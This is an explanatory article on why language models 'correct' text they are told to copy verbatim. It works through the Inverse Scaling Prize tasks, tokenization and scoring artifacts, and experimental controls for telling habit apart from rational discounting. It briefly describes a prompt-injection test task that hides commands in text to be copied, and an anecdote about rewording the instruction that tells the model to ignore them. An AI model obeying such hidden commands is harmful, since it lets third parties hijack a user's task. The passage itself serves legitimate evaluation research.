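# Rational prior weighting or habit: how to tell why a language model ignored an instruction

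## The error and the explanations that compete for it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give a familiar answer when the prompt asks for an unfamiliar one. One test of this, Resisting Correction, asks the model only to copy text. The prompt opens with the instruction "Repeat the input" and shows two ordinary sentences, each followed by an exact copy. It then gives a sentence with a misspelling: "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The model should copy "prios" as written, but it often writes "priors" instead.

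A corrected typo does little harm in itself. The same error matters more when someone needs a verbatim transcript or gives a model a document newer than its training. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the test and points to the second case, in which a model that can't set aside what it learned in training may keep giving outdated answers even when the prompt contains the new facts.

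The output alone doesn't reveal the cause of the error. A careful secretary who finds "prios" in a letter would type "priors", reasonably assuming that the writer's finger slipped, and a typist working out of habit would type the same word. The difference shows only when the writer adds "leave that spelling alone, it's a product name", because the secretary then stops correcting the word and the typist may not.

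### How a model arrives at a word

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole common words and sometimes pieces of rare ones. Its developers first train it on a huge collection of text, mostly from the internet. This training has a single objective, next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to each token that might come next, given the text so far. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the probabilities fit the text well. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

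The context is everything in the prompt, including instructions, examples and attached documents. The prior is what the model expects from training, before it takes the context into account. After "larger language models will follow", the prior favours real words over "prios", which hardly ever occurs in print, but the context favours "prios" because the sentence to be copied has it at that point. A prior-driven error is a wrong output that matches the prior instead of the context.

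A model trained only to predict the next token continues text and has no special tendency to obey instructions in it. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, a further round of training on what people consider good responses to requests. In one common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In two model families that McKenzie and colleagues tested, instruction tuning was associated with a worse trend on the copying error, contrary to what one might expect.

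Developers train reasoning models, which came later, to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On a copying task, that chain can include a line such as "the input has a misspelling, and the instruction is to repeat it".

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Next-token prediction improves steadily as developers add parameters, data and computing power, and performance on most other tasks improves with it. Inverse scaling occurs when models do worse on a task as they get better at prediction. In 2022 McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find such tasks. Each entry included at least 300 examples and results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to catch tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no second or grand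 prizes.

The organisers grouped four of the winners under the label "strong prior". One of them, Prompt Injection, hides commands inside the text to be copied and raises separate issues. In the other three, a familiar answer conflicts with the instructed one.

Resisting Correction has 7,344 items. Some contain a typo, as in the "prios" sentence, and others change one word of a famous quotation or make a singular noun plural. Memo Trap has 936 items built on well-known phrases. One asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow", so the right continuation is "heavy" rather than the memorised "fonder". Redefine has 1,244 items that give a symbol or word a new meaning. One redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, so the right answer is 4 rather than the usual 3.

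To check the labels, the organisers had crowd workers answer a random sample of at least 50 items from each task. The workers agreed with the labels 100% of the time on all three tasks. So people find these prompts clear, though a model may still read them differently.

The organisers scored each item by comparing the probabilities a model gave to two permitted answers, rather than letting it write freely. Suppose a model gives "priors" a probability of 0.30 and "prios" 0.10, with the remaining 0.60 spread over everything else. The two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25 when rescaled to add up to one, and the item counts as an error. Random guessing would score 50%.

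On Resisting Correction, small models usually repeated the odd word, and larger ones failed more often. Google's PaLM, Meta's OPT, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla showed signs of recovery at the largest sizes, but Chinchilla was the only family whose largest model beat its smallest. On Memo Trap, most families got steadily worse with size. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model when the paper came out, scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. The Redefine results were noisier, but in every family the largest model did worse than the smallest, and more than half of the families ended at or below chance.

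McKenzie and colleagues explain the pattern by two sources of information, the training text stored in the weights and the prompt. Larger models seem to rely more on the training text. This is plausible, and it also explains why the small models do oddly well, because a model with a shaky grasp of spelling has no strong expectation to overcome and can copy easily. But "strong prior" describes both the secretary and the typist, since both expect "priors". The term doesn't distinguish an expectation that enters a sensible judgement about what the user meant from one that simply overrides the instruction.

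The way the tasks were selected is another reason for caution. Entrants searched for tasks on which bigger models fail, and the organisers rewarded those who found them. The results show that such tasks exist and that the pattern held across several developers' models, but they don't measure how often an ordinary request goes wrong in this way.

### Where the tests stand now

These results predate reasoning models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) reran nine of the prize tasks on three reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They varied how long each model reasoned to see whether its accuracy changed. For Claude, they combined a token budget with prompts ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For the OpenAI models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings.

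Longer reasoning helped all three models on Resisting Correction. On Memo Trap, it helped o3 and o4-mini, but Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy when extended reasoning was turned on, then held steady as the reasoning got longer. On Redefine, Claude improved and the two OpenAI models barely changed. The experiment compares each model with itself at different reasoning lengths, so it can't show whether larger models still do worse than smaller ones. Only Claude has a true "no reasoning" baseline, because Gema and colleagues couldn't switch reasoning off in the OpenAI models.

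Another experiment in the same paper suggests that reasoning is not a reliable cure. Gema and colleagues took a simple counting question, whose answer is always 2, and worded it to resemble a famous paradox. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate with longer reasoning. But in one of the set-ups, adding more distracting material raised o3's accuracy. The suggested reason is that the extra material made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 answered the easy question actually in the prompt. If so, a familiar cue can trigger a familiar response throughout a chain of reasoning, not just in a single word.

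Nobody appears to have published results for all three prize tasks on the frontier models of 2026. Memo Trap is still in use, but on smaller models. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, which gave the memorised ending on 66.7% of items and the instructed one on 30.0%. The paper also used a separate set of factual conflicts to compute a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes answers based on memory from answers based on the prompt. Pushing the activity towards the prompt side raised the share of instructed endings to 53.3%. The model could therefore produce the right word on many of the items it had been getting wrong, which means that misreading the instruction or being unable to follow it can't explain all of its errors.

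For stronger models, the closest test to Resisting Correction is the "Intentional Textual Flaws" category of *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several Chinese universities that collects instructions that run against the conventions of ordinary training. On the category's English items, OpenAI's o3 scored 88.37% and GPT-5 83.72%. The open model Qwen3-30B scored 47.29% in its reasoning version and 13.95in its plain instruction-tuned version. With only 43 English items, each is worth more than two points, so the gap between o3 and GPT-5 means very little, but the gap between the Qwen versions is too wide for a few items to explain. Size also helped, contrary to the pattern in the Inverse Scaling Prize, with the much larger Qwen3-235B scoring 35.66% without reasoning.

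With redefined words, models sometimes make the opposite error and give the context too much weight. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) supplied odd meanings for words in translation tasks. The models used the supplied meaning 75.07% of the time, and often did so even when instructed to ignore it. Changing "means" to "may mean" lowered the rate to 57.34%, with a drop in every model. So at least some of the time, the weight a model gives to odd context depends on how firmly the prompt states it.

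Even success on such a task is ambiguous. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), an instruction that "letter" means "mouse" raised the probability of the model writing that the cat chased a tiny gray "letter" from 0% to 59%. The paper interprets this as priming, in which a word becomes likelier because it has just appeared. A primed model would pass Redefine without reasoning about the new definition.

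Current systems can fail at copying too. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus on strings of a thousand letters, made by repeating a short block of a's and b's and then flipping letters at random. Each flip is like "prios", a small break in a pattern that a model may be inclined to correct. But failures on this test are weak evidence about priors, because long strings cause other problems, such as losing the place, and the Gemini and Qwen runs had reasoning set low or off.

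Recent evidence does not consistently support the idea that bigger models rely more on their training. *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026) found that, in two families of open models, the largest models were four times as resistant to false statements in the prompt as the smallest, but twice as prone to copy arbitrary tokens from it. A misspelled word in a meaningful sentence does not fit neatly into either category. The expected pattern does still appear elsewhere. *When Less is More* (2026) reports that when models compress a text for later use, larger ones can preserve the source less faithfully than smaller ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) collected 375 cases in which a larger model that handles both images and text did worse than a smaller one. Step-by-step reasoning removed the median deficit, but a clear deficit remained in 25.6% of the cases.

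### What would make it a habit

"Habit" has a stricter meaning in psychology than in conversation. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition in cognitive neuroscience, which is automatic behaviour triggered by a stimulus and not driven by a representation of a current goal. A behaviour counts as a habit if it continues when the person no longer wants its outcome, regardless of how often or how quickly they do it.

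The classic test is outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) ran an early version with rats. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received a second kind whether or not they pressed. Adams and Dickinson then gave half of the rats an aversion to the food they had earned and the other half an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by pairing the food with an injection that makes the animal ill. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever, which no longer produced any food.

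Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so general queasiness can't explain the difference. By this test the rats' pressing was goal-directed, because it depended on whether they wanted the food. If it had been a habit, they would have kept pressing at the same rate for a food they would now refuse.

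The logic of the test depends on withholding the food. If pellets had kept arriving, a rat could have learned during the test that the lever now brings something nasty, and a decline in pressing would have shown only that rats learn. Without pellets, the rat has to combine its existing knowledge that pressing brings this food with its existing knowledge that this food is now bad.

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, set out the computational version of the contrast. One kind of agent keeps a model of what leads to what and works out the value of an action when it needs it. In the simplest case:

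value of pressing = chance that a press brings a pellet × present worth of a pellet

Suppose a lever press has a 0.5 chance of producing a pellet worth 10. An agent that multiplies the two values pressing at 5. If the pellet spoils and its worth drops to −2, that value becomes −1 at once, with no further experience of the lever. Another kind of agent has stored the 5 and looks it up. This is quick and takes little computation, but the stored value changes only through new presses and their results, so the agent still acts on 5 after the food spoils. Such a stored value is a reasonable model of a habit.

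Animal evidence suggests that heavy practice alone is not enough to infer habit, so the test is still needed even for a phrase like "Absence makes the heart grow fonder", which a language model has presumably met a great many times. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, spoiling the food still made them press less, which indicates that pressing had not become a habit. In other set-ups, about 360 rewarded presses had been enough for a habit to form. The predictability of the reward mattered, since rats trained with the tone formed a habit when every tone brought a pellet but not when only half of them did. In people, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports no detectable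 habit after three days of heavy practice.

The test can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the experimenter fails to make the outcome worthless, an animal or person has no reason to stop acting to get it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed action is then mistaken for habit.

For a language model, the cue is the familiar phrase, the response is the familiar word, and the outcome is whatever the correction achieves for the user. The analogy is loose especially because a rat learns by getting sick that the outcome is now bad, while a model reads a sentence stating that a correction would now do damage. A model that ignores the sentence might be acting from habit or might not have understood it. Any such experiment therefore needs a positive control, a condition showing that the model can read, understand and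 carry out the instruction.

### Five explanations and their predictions

The first possibility is that the error is an artifact of tokenization or scoring. The tokenizer may split a rare string such as "prios" into pieces, and a scoring rule may penalise an answer that a human reader would accept. McKenzie and colleagues concede that on Memo Trap, a model that begins with the memorised word might still go on to write a longer, novel ending.

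Unclear wording would also produce this error. "Repeat the input" can mean "reproduce every letter" or "say the sentence again", and under the second reading a corrected sentence is a good answer.

Rational discounting means giving surprising context less weight in proportion to the probability that it is a mistake. Under this explanation, the model writes "priors" because most people who type "prios" mean "priors", and it would stop making the correction if the evidence for a typo went away.

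Under the habit explanation, the familiar cue triggers the familiar word regardless of the consequences. The instruction may have no effect on that word even if the model interprets the instruction correctly.

Last comes trained convention. During instruction tuning, people may have rewarded answers that quietly repaired users' mistakes, and the model now repairs by default.

Three changes to the prompt help to distinguish these explanations. An experimenter can clarify the wording, for instance by asking for a character-by-character copy. In an assurance test, the experimenter tells the model that the odd text is deliberate and measures how much of the error remains. In a stakes test, the experimenter changes how much harm a wrong correction would do, keeps the evidence about the typo fixed, and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

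| Explanation | Clearer wording | Oddity declared deliberate | Higher cost of correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization or scoring artifact | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Unclear wording | Error falls sharply | Error falls, since the statement also clarifies the task | Little change, unless the stakes reveal what the user wants |
| Rational discounting | Modest fall, if clearer wording makes a slip less likely | Error nearly disappears | Error falls as the cost rises |
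| Habit | Little change | Much of the error remains | Little change |
| Trained convention | Depends on the requests used in training | Error falls if training included such exceptions | Little change, unless training rewarded attention to cost |

Rational discounting predicts that the model's choice will depend on the stakes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that "prios" is a slip, and that leaving a real slip uncorrected causes a loss of 1 unit. If a wrong correction also causes a loss of 1, correcting is better, because its expected loss is 0.1, compared with 0.9 for copying. If a wrong correction causes a loss of 20, the expected loss from correcting rises to 2 and copying is better, even though the probability of a slip is still 90%. A habitual response, by definition, does not depend on the consequences, so it would be the same in both cases.

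The artifact and habit rows look almost the same, so when a model ignores all three changes, the cause could be a habit or a scoring error by the experimenter. This is the practical reason to deal with artifacts first. The experimenter can swap in odd words that split into tokens differently, or let the model write freely and read what it wrote. Either change should alter the result if it is an artifact, and leave it roughly the same if it comes from a habit.

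The row for trained convention is the vaguest because that explanation is about where the behaviour came from, while habit and rational discounting are about how it works now. Training that rewarded repairs could have produced either a habit or a well-founded belief that users make typos. Comparing the same model before and after instruction tuning is the more direct check on trained convention.

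The explanations can combine, even within one response. For example, a word split into awkward pieces may look more like a typo, which gives a rational reader more reason to correct it. Different explanations can also apply to different items in the same test. A model with a 30% error rate might misread the instruction on a third of those errors, reasonably guess that the text contains a typo on another third, and recite famous quotations by rote on the rest. Each change to the prompt would then remove part of the error, and an experimenter who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the model is mildly rational about everything.

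## Ruling out tokenization and scoring artifacts

A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each piece with a number. The model looks up learned values for each number and computes with those, not directly with the letters of "prios". Its output is also numbers, which the tokenizer turns back into text. A copying error that starts in this conversion is weak evidence of how the model weighs an instruction against its prior.

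### How a word becomes tokens

Developers build the vocabulary from a large sample of text before training the model. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, merges them into a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. "T" and "h" might become "th", and later "th" and "e" become "the". Frequent words end up as one piece, while rare words stay in several. Most tokenizers split the text at spaces before learning any merges, so a token can't span two words. Liu (2026) reports in *Between Language and Models* that essentially all current language models work this way.

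A misspelling is usually rarer than the correct word, so a tokenizer usually splits it into more tokens, and those tokens can be misleading. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the tokenizers it examined split the old spelling "capitall" into "capit" and "all".

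But a tokenizer built on web text full of "teh" may give that typo its own token, and correct words can be split into several. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) lists "bury" as two tokens and "Ostriches" as four. So an experimenter has to run each test word through the tested model's tokenizer. The examples below assume, for illustration, that " priors" is one token (with its leading space) and that " prios" splits into " pri" and "os".

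### Letters, steps and boundaries

The split could cause a copying error in several ways. The most familiar is that the model has no easy access to the letters inside a token and has to learn them indirectly from training text. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that this is the usual explanation for why models counted only two Rs in "strawberry", and that recent models still get small variants of the question wrong. Knowledge of letters varies widely between models. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, while Amber-6.7B spelled only 58.86% of its own correctly.

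Copying a word requires less information than spelling it, though. A model can reproduce " pri" and "os" by repeating the two tokens, even without information about which letters they contain. Copying is more likely to fail if the model represents the misspelling and the real word so similarly that the difference is lost.

Models do repair some typos internally. Tsuji and colleagues gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word defined, using only items that each model got right when the definition was clean. With one typo in the definition, the smallest Gemma 2 model still got 86% right and the largest 95%. They then switched off the 0.5% of the smallest model's neurons (its internal units) that responded most specifically to typos. Accuracy fell to 73%, compared with 87% when they switched off random neurons. Accuracy on clean definitions also fell, to 84%, so these neurons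 do more than fix typos. Internal repair helps a model understand a careless writer but could be harmful when the task is to copy that writer. It is also more than an artifact, since either rational discounting or habit could work through it.

A second problem is that strings with more tokens give the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a rare string takes four tokens, a common word takes one, and the model copies each token correctly with probability 0.97. The chance of copying the whole rare string correctly is 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. The model would then miscopy the rare string about 11% of the time and the common word 3% of the time, even if neither doubt about the spelling nor habit played a role.

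The effect should be much larger in long outputs. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on writing Python code that contained 100, 300 or 500 long decimal numbers supplied in the prompt. One batch of prompts asked for a variable for each number, and the other asked for code that added the numbers up. A checker searched the code for every number as an exact string. With 100 numbers, 44% of the runs in the first batch and 39% in the second contained every number. None of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500 numbers did. The average share of numbers found fell from 63% with 100 numbers to 16% with 300 and 7% with 500.

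These errors don't come from priors, because a random decimal has no famous version for the model to fall back on. Small independent slips can't explain them either. The open model gpt-oss-120b copied every number correctly in roughly 200 runs of 100 numbers each, about 20,000 in total. Even if it made one slip per 5,000 numbers, about 90% of its 500-number lists should have been perfect. None were, and the best contained only 271 of the numbers. Haque and colleagues suggest that the models lose their place or hit a limit on output length, but they didn't have the output lengths needed to confirm truncation. More than half of all 500-number runs contained none of the numbers. Failures on such long lists are weak evidence about how a model handles one odd word in a short sentence, so a copying control should be about as long as the test.

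The third problem arises when a prompt ends partway through a token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, give the example of a prompt that stops at "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but Llama-3.2-1B gives it a probability of only 0.002. In the model's training text, "processing" was a single token, so the separate tokens "process" and "in" were evidence of a different word.

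Xu and colleagues measured the effect with a task much like Resisting Correction. The prompt gave the model a sentence to repeat and the start of the repetition. In one condition, the supplied start ended after a complete word that was only part of a token, which happens often in Chinese, in German compounds and in code. In the other, it ended at the previous token boundary. In Chinese, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 94% of the time from the token boundary and 15% of the time from the word boundary. In code, the figures were 88% and 5%. Across all models and domains, accuracy was 61 to 96 percentage points lower from the word boundary.

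Larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have fitted the tokenizer's patterns more closely. A badly placed prompt ending could therefore produce results that look just like inverse scaling.

The published examples from Resisting Correction and Memo Trap seem to avoid this tokenization problem. Their prompts end after a complete English word, and the options begin with a space, as English tokens normally do. Chat systems mostly avoid it too, because special markers separate the user's prompt from the reply. But leaving a space at the end of a prompt or translating the task into Chinese could reintroduce the problem.

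### What the prize's scoring rule measures

When McKenzie and colleagues compared the two permitted options, they calculated the probability of each as the product of its token probabilities, each taken after the tokens before it:

probability of " prios" = probability of " pri" × probability of "os" after " pri"

If those are 0.50 and 0.90, " prios" gets their product, 0.45. If " priors" gets 0.30, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives 0.60 for " prios" and 0.40 for " priors", and the item counts as correct.

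Multiplying token probabilities lowers the score of the option with more tokens, but it reduces accuracy less than one might expect. In the four-step example, the odd string keeps a probability of 0.89, and all other continuations share the remaining 0.11, so the familiar word can't win. For it to win, the probability at each of the four steps would have to drop below about 0.84, and nearly all of the lost probability would have to go to that one word. Compounding errors should therefore show up more in free writing than in the prize's accuracy figures.

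Other scoring rules can reverse a close result. Altıntaş and colleagues divide the logarithm of an option's probability by its length in bytes, where an ordinary English letter or a space is one byte. Suppose " prios" has a probability of 0.33 and " priors" 0.30. The prize's rule picks " prios". Under the byte rule, " prios" scores −1.109 ÷ 6, or −0.185, and " priors" scores −1.204 ÷ 7, or −0.172. " priors" now scores higher, so the model is marked wrong even though its probabilities haven't changed.

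An option that stops partway through a token causes a different distortion. After "natural language", Llama assigns " processing" a probability of 0.788 and " processin" only 0.0000135, even though any text that continues with " processing" also continues with " processin". Xu and colleagues explain that the score for the shorter string leaves out cases where the model would have used the single token for the whole word. Options should therefore end at word boundaries.

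McKenzie and colleagues concede a flaw in Memo Trap that also comes from comparing fixed options. On the "heavy" item, a model might be about to write "fonder, and the suitcase heavy", which follows the instruction. They suggest adding a full stop to each option, so that "fonder." would have to end the sentence. The options in their printed example already have full stops, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the score still depends only on the probabilities of the two options. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "fonder" followed by a comma, 0.05 to "fonder." and 0.02 to "heavy." After the two options are rescaled to sum to 1, "fonder." has 0.71 and the item counts as an error, though the model would most likely have written a longer ending that might have been correct.

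### Controls and what their results would show

The easiest control is to let the model write freely and read the result. If the model favours "priors" in the forced choice but writes "prios" freely, the scoring produced the error. If it also writes "priors" freely, the error is real and the experimenter can look for its cause.

Scoring for free text also needs to distinguish between kinds of error. Haque and colleagues' checker counts a rounded number as missing, which suits a test of exact transcription but would hide the difference between rounding and omission. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to extract contract clauses word for word and return them in a structured data format. Qwen3-8B matched the target exactly on 16% of items before further training on the task and 96% after it. A jump that large suggests that many of the early failures were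 errors in formatting or in where to stop, and that the model could already reproduce most of the words.

Next, the experimenter can replace the misspelling with an ordinary wrong word that has as many tokens as the familiar one. For example, the sentence might become "larger language models will follow prices over directions", if "prices" and "priors" are both single tokens. Copying the wrong word then takes no more steps than correcting it. If the model still writes "priors", fragmentation can't be the reason. If the model copies "prices" correctly, the result is harder to interpret, because "prices" also looks less like a typo and would give a rational reader less reason for doubt. Resisting Correction already includes altered quotations and changed plurals, so an experimenter could score the ordinary-word items separately.

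When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of 14 models switched to a wrong answer, though both words are single tokens. The question tested understanding, so the result shows only that a wrong word can disrupt a model without being split into several tokens.

A cleaner control keeps every letter the same and changes only the split. Jain, Day and Can (2026) call this retokenization in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. For example, "probable" is normally one token but can also be split into "prob" and "able". For the copying task, an experimenter could supply "prios" in several splits. If the correction rate changes with the split, tokenization contributes to the error, because nothing else has changed. If the rate doesn't change, the particular split doesn't matter. The control requires direct access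 to the model's token input, which open models allow.

Jain and colleagues tried the method on mathematics, coding and general knowledge questions but did not test copying. Their models usually still recognised the task under an unusual split, but their answers varied. In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published training stages, the internal differences between splits shrank during training but did not disappear, and in the final layer they grew. A small effect on copying would therefore be unsurprising. Tsuji and colleagues used a related control. They split "young" into "y" and "oung" so that it had as many tokens as the typo "youneg", which let them separate the effect of the typo from the effect of the extra token.

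As a positive control for copying, the experimenter replaces "prios" with a random string that has the same number of tokens. If the model copies the random string but corrects "prios", it can evidently copy unfamiliar strings, so the familiar word must be causing the correction. If it fails on both, it may be bad at copying rare strings.

Small models can fail this control when the strings are long. Zhang and colleagues had three models copy random strings in the style of security keys. Ministral-8B copied 43% of them exactly, Qwen3-4B 54% and Qwen3-8B 67%. The mistakes clustered where the correct token lost narrowly to another. In one case the model wrote "Ipv" for "IPv", which doesn't look like a correction because "IPv" (as in "IPv6") is the more familiar string. An add-on trained to slightly adjust these close decisions raised the exact-match rates to between 75% and 100%.

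The random string used as a control should also be short and free of repeats. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that frontier models that accurately copy random strings fail on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many, stopped early or returned nothing. One possible explanation, from *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, is that a model copies by finding an earlier stretch of text that matches what it has just written and then producing whatever came next. Repetition creates many such matches, and the model can follow the wrong one.

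The last control compares subword models with byte-level models, which read text one byte at a time. A byte-level model needs one fewer step to write "prios" than "priors", so extra steps can't explain why it corrects the typo. If byte-level models correct the typo as often as otherwise identical subword models, subword tokenization is not responsible. If they correct it much less often, subword tokenization probably contributes.

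Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, training data and starting weights but different tokenizers. One is byte-level, with a vocabulary of 259 entries. The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions with and without errors and measured the share of accuracy lost. With English spelling and grammar mistakes, the byte-level model lost 4% of its accuracy, against an average of 11% for all 14. With broader English noise, such as scanning errors and stray spaces, its advantage nearly disappeared, with a loss of 14% against an average of 15%. The models also processed different amounts of text, which complicates the comparison. All trained on the same number of tokens, but byte tokens are short, so the byte-level model processed about 100 gigabytes of text while one of the others processed 471.

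These figures also don't predict which model would copy better. Most research on typos measures how well a model performs despite them. For instance, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* that typos lowered the performance of 18 open models on a range of tasks. A model that always read "prios" as "priors" would do well on such a test and badly on Resisting Correction. The copying task still has to be run on matched byte-level and subword models.

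*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a method for calculating byte-level probabilities from an existing subword model. When Xu and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-32B, accuracy on their repetition task rose to 100% in Chinese, German and code. The method removes the boundary problem, but it is only a partial substitute for a model trained on bytes, because the model still learned from subword tokens. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found that a model can also rewrite misspellings shown as images, which don't pass through the text tokenizer as input.

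### Errors without a misspelling

Redefine has no misspellings for a tokenizer to split. In the example that sets π to 462, the competing answers, 4 and 3, are single characters. Some tokenizers group digits in threes, though, so "462" may be a single token that the model has to know begins with 4. Asking for the first digit of 462 without mentioning π would test whether it knows this. This is unlikely to be a serious problem, since every model in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* got the first character of its tokens right more than 94% of the time. Memo Trap's "heavy" is also an everyday word. Even if tokenization explained every corrected typo, it would leave most of the errors on these two tasks unexplained.

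## Ruling out unclear instructions

Even if the scoring is sound and the model really does write "priors" where the prompt has "prios", it may have followed the instruction as it understood it. "Repeat the input" can mean copying every character or only the words. The two worked examples in the prompt don't show which meaning is intended, because their sentences contain no mistakes, so an exact copy and a corrected copy look the same.

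### What full agreement among people proves

Pattern Match Suppression, another winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, has a more obvious problem with its wording. One item asks for six symbols "alternating between two symbols (A B) but ending unexpectedly" and supplies the first five (A, B, A, B, A). The intended answer is A, because the pattern predicts B. But C would also be unexpected, and a model that gives more weight to "alternating" could reasonably write B. The scoring rule compares only A with B, so it excludes C, but "alternating" still conflicts with "ending unexpectedly". McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that "unexpected" is underspecified. Every model did badly on the task's 1,428 items, and among the larger ones only two versions of GPT-4 and an instruction-tuned GPT-3 series got any right.

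Yet the crowd workers agreed with all of the sampled labels on this task, as they did on the copying task. McKenzie and colleagues infer that people understand "unexpected" as intended. The agreement is good evidence for the labels, but it doesn't show that the instruction has only one reading, because it measures only what the workers chose, not how sure they were. If every worker thought the experimenter was 80% likely to want an exact copy and 20% likely to want a corrected one, they would all choose the exact copy. A model that had learned the opposite probabilities from its training text would write "priors" just as consistently.

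*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for factual questions. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model with information about only the later film has one answer available, although the question is just as ambiguous. The paper calls the ambiguity in the question "world ambiguity" and the ambiguity available to a particular model "model ambiguity". Tang and colleagues found that larger models could produce more of the valid answers. If the same holds for instructions, which they didn't test, a small model might copy "prios" correctly because it has no second reading in which the copy should be tidied up.

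Their method for finding a model's interpretations would also work for the copying task. The experimenter asks the model for all plausible answers, has it write a clarified question for each one, and then has it answer those questions afresh. An answer counts as available to the model only if the model reliably gives it again when asked the clarified question.

### An anecdote about one word

Some informal evidence suggests that small changes in wording matter. In Prompt Injection, the prize task with commands hidden in text to be copied or capitalised, the model is told not to follow instructions "in the following sentences". A commenter on the forum post announcing the winners thought "sentences" was vague and replaced it with "inputs". OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early instruction-tuned model, then gave the right answer.

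This is an anecdote about one model, and the commenter didn't say how many items they tried. The prompt labels each sentence "Input:", so the new word may have worked by matching that label rather than by making the instruction clearer. The commenter also reported fixing the problem without changing the instruction, by starting the last sentence with a lower-case letter like the sentences before it.

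A proper test would run the original and the reworded prompt on all 1,000 items and on several models. It would also include substitutes that are no clearer than "sentences", such as "lines", to see whether any change of word has the same effect. People who didn't know the results would judge which versions were clearer.

### Grading the wording from vague to exact

To apply the same idea more generally, the experimenter writes several paraphrases of the instruction at each level from vague to exact, and keeps the text to be copied the same. Human raters see each instruction with both the exact copy and the corrected one, and mark every output that would satisfy it. This is better than asking raters what they would answer, because a rater can accept both outputs. The experimenter then plots the model's error rate against the share of raters who accepted the corrected copy.

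The numbers below are invented to show what the plot might look like.

| Instruction | Raters who accept "priors" | Error if unclear wording is the cause | Error if it contributes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me that sentence again." | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| "Repeat the input." | 40% | 35% | 57% |
| "Repeat the input exactly." | 10% | 9% | 54% |
| "Copy the input character by character and change nothing." | 0% | 0% | 52% |

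If unclear wording fully explains the error, the model will stop making it under the most exact instruction. If half of the copies are still wrong there, something else is causing those errors. The size of the drop in errors is harder to interpret, because an exact instruction also hints that the spelling matters, and a rational reader would then be slower to assume that an odd spelling is a mistake. For the same reason, the last instruction doesn't mention misspellings, and telling the model that the odd text is deliberate is a separate test.

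*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) shows why each level needs several paraphrases. A single pair of prompts from the study could have suggested either that full instructions help or that they hurt. Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts with ten full instructions on each of three classification tasks, using Llama models. On a set of film reviews, full instructions raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 69% to 85% and reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 7 points to 4. On news articles, full instructions lowered accuracy when Pecher and colleagues compared the probabilities of the permitted labels.

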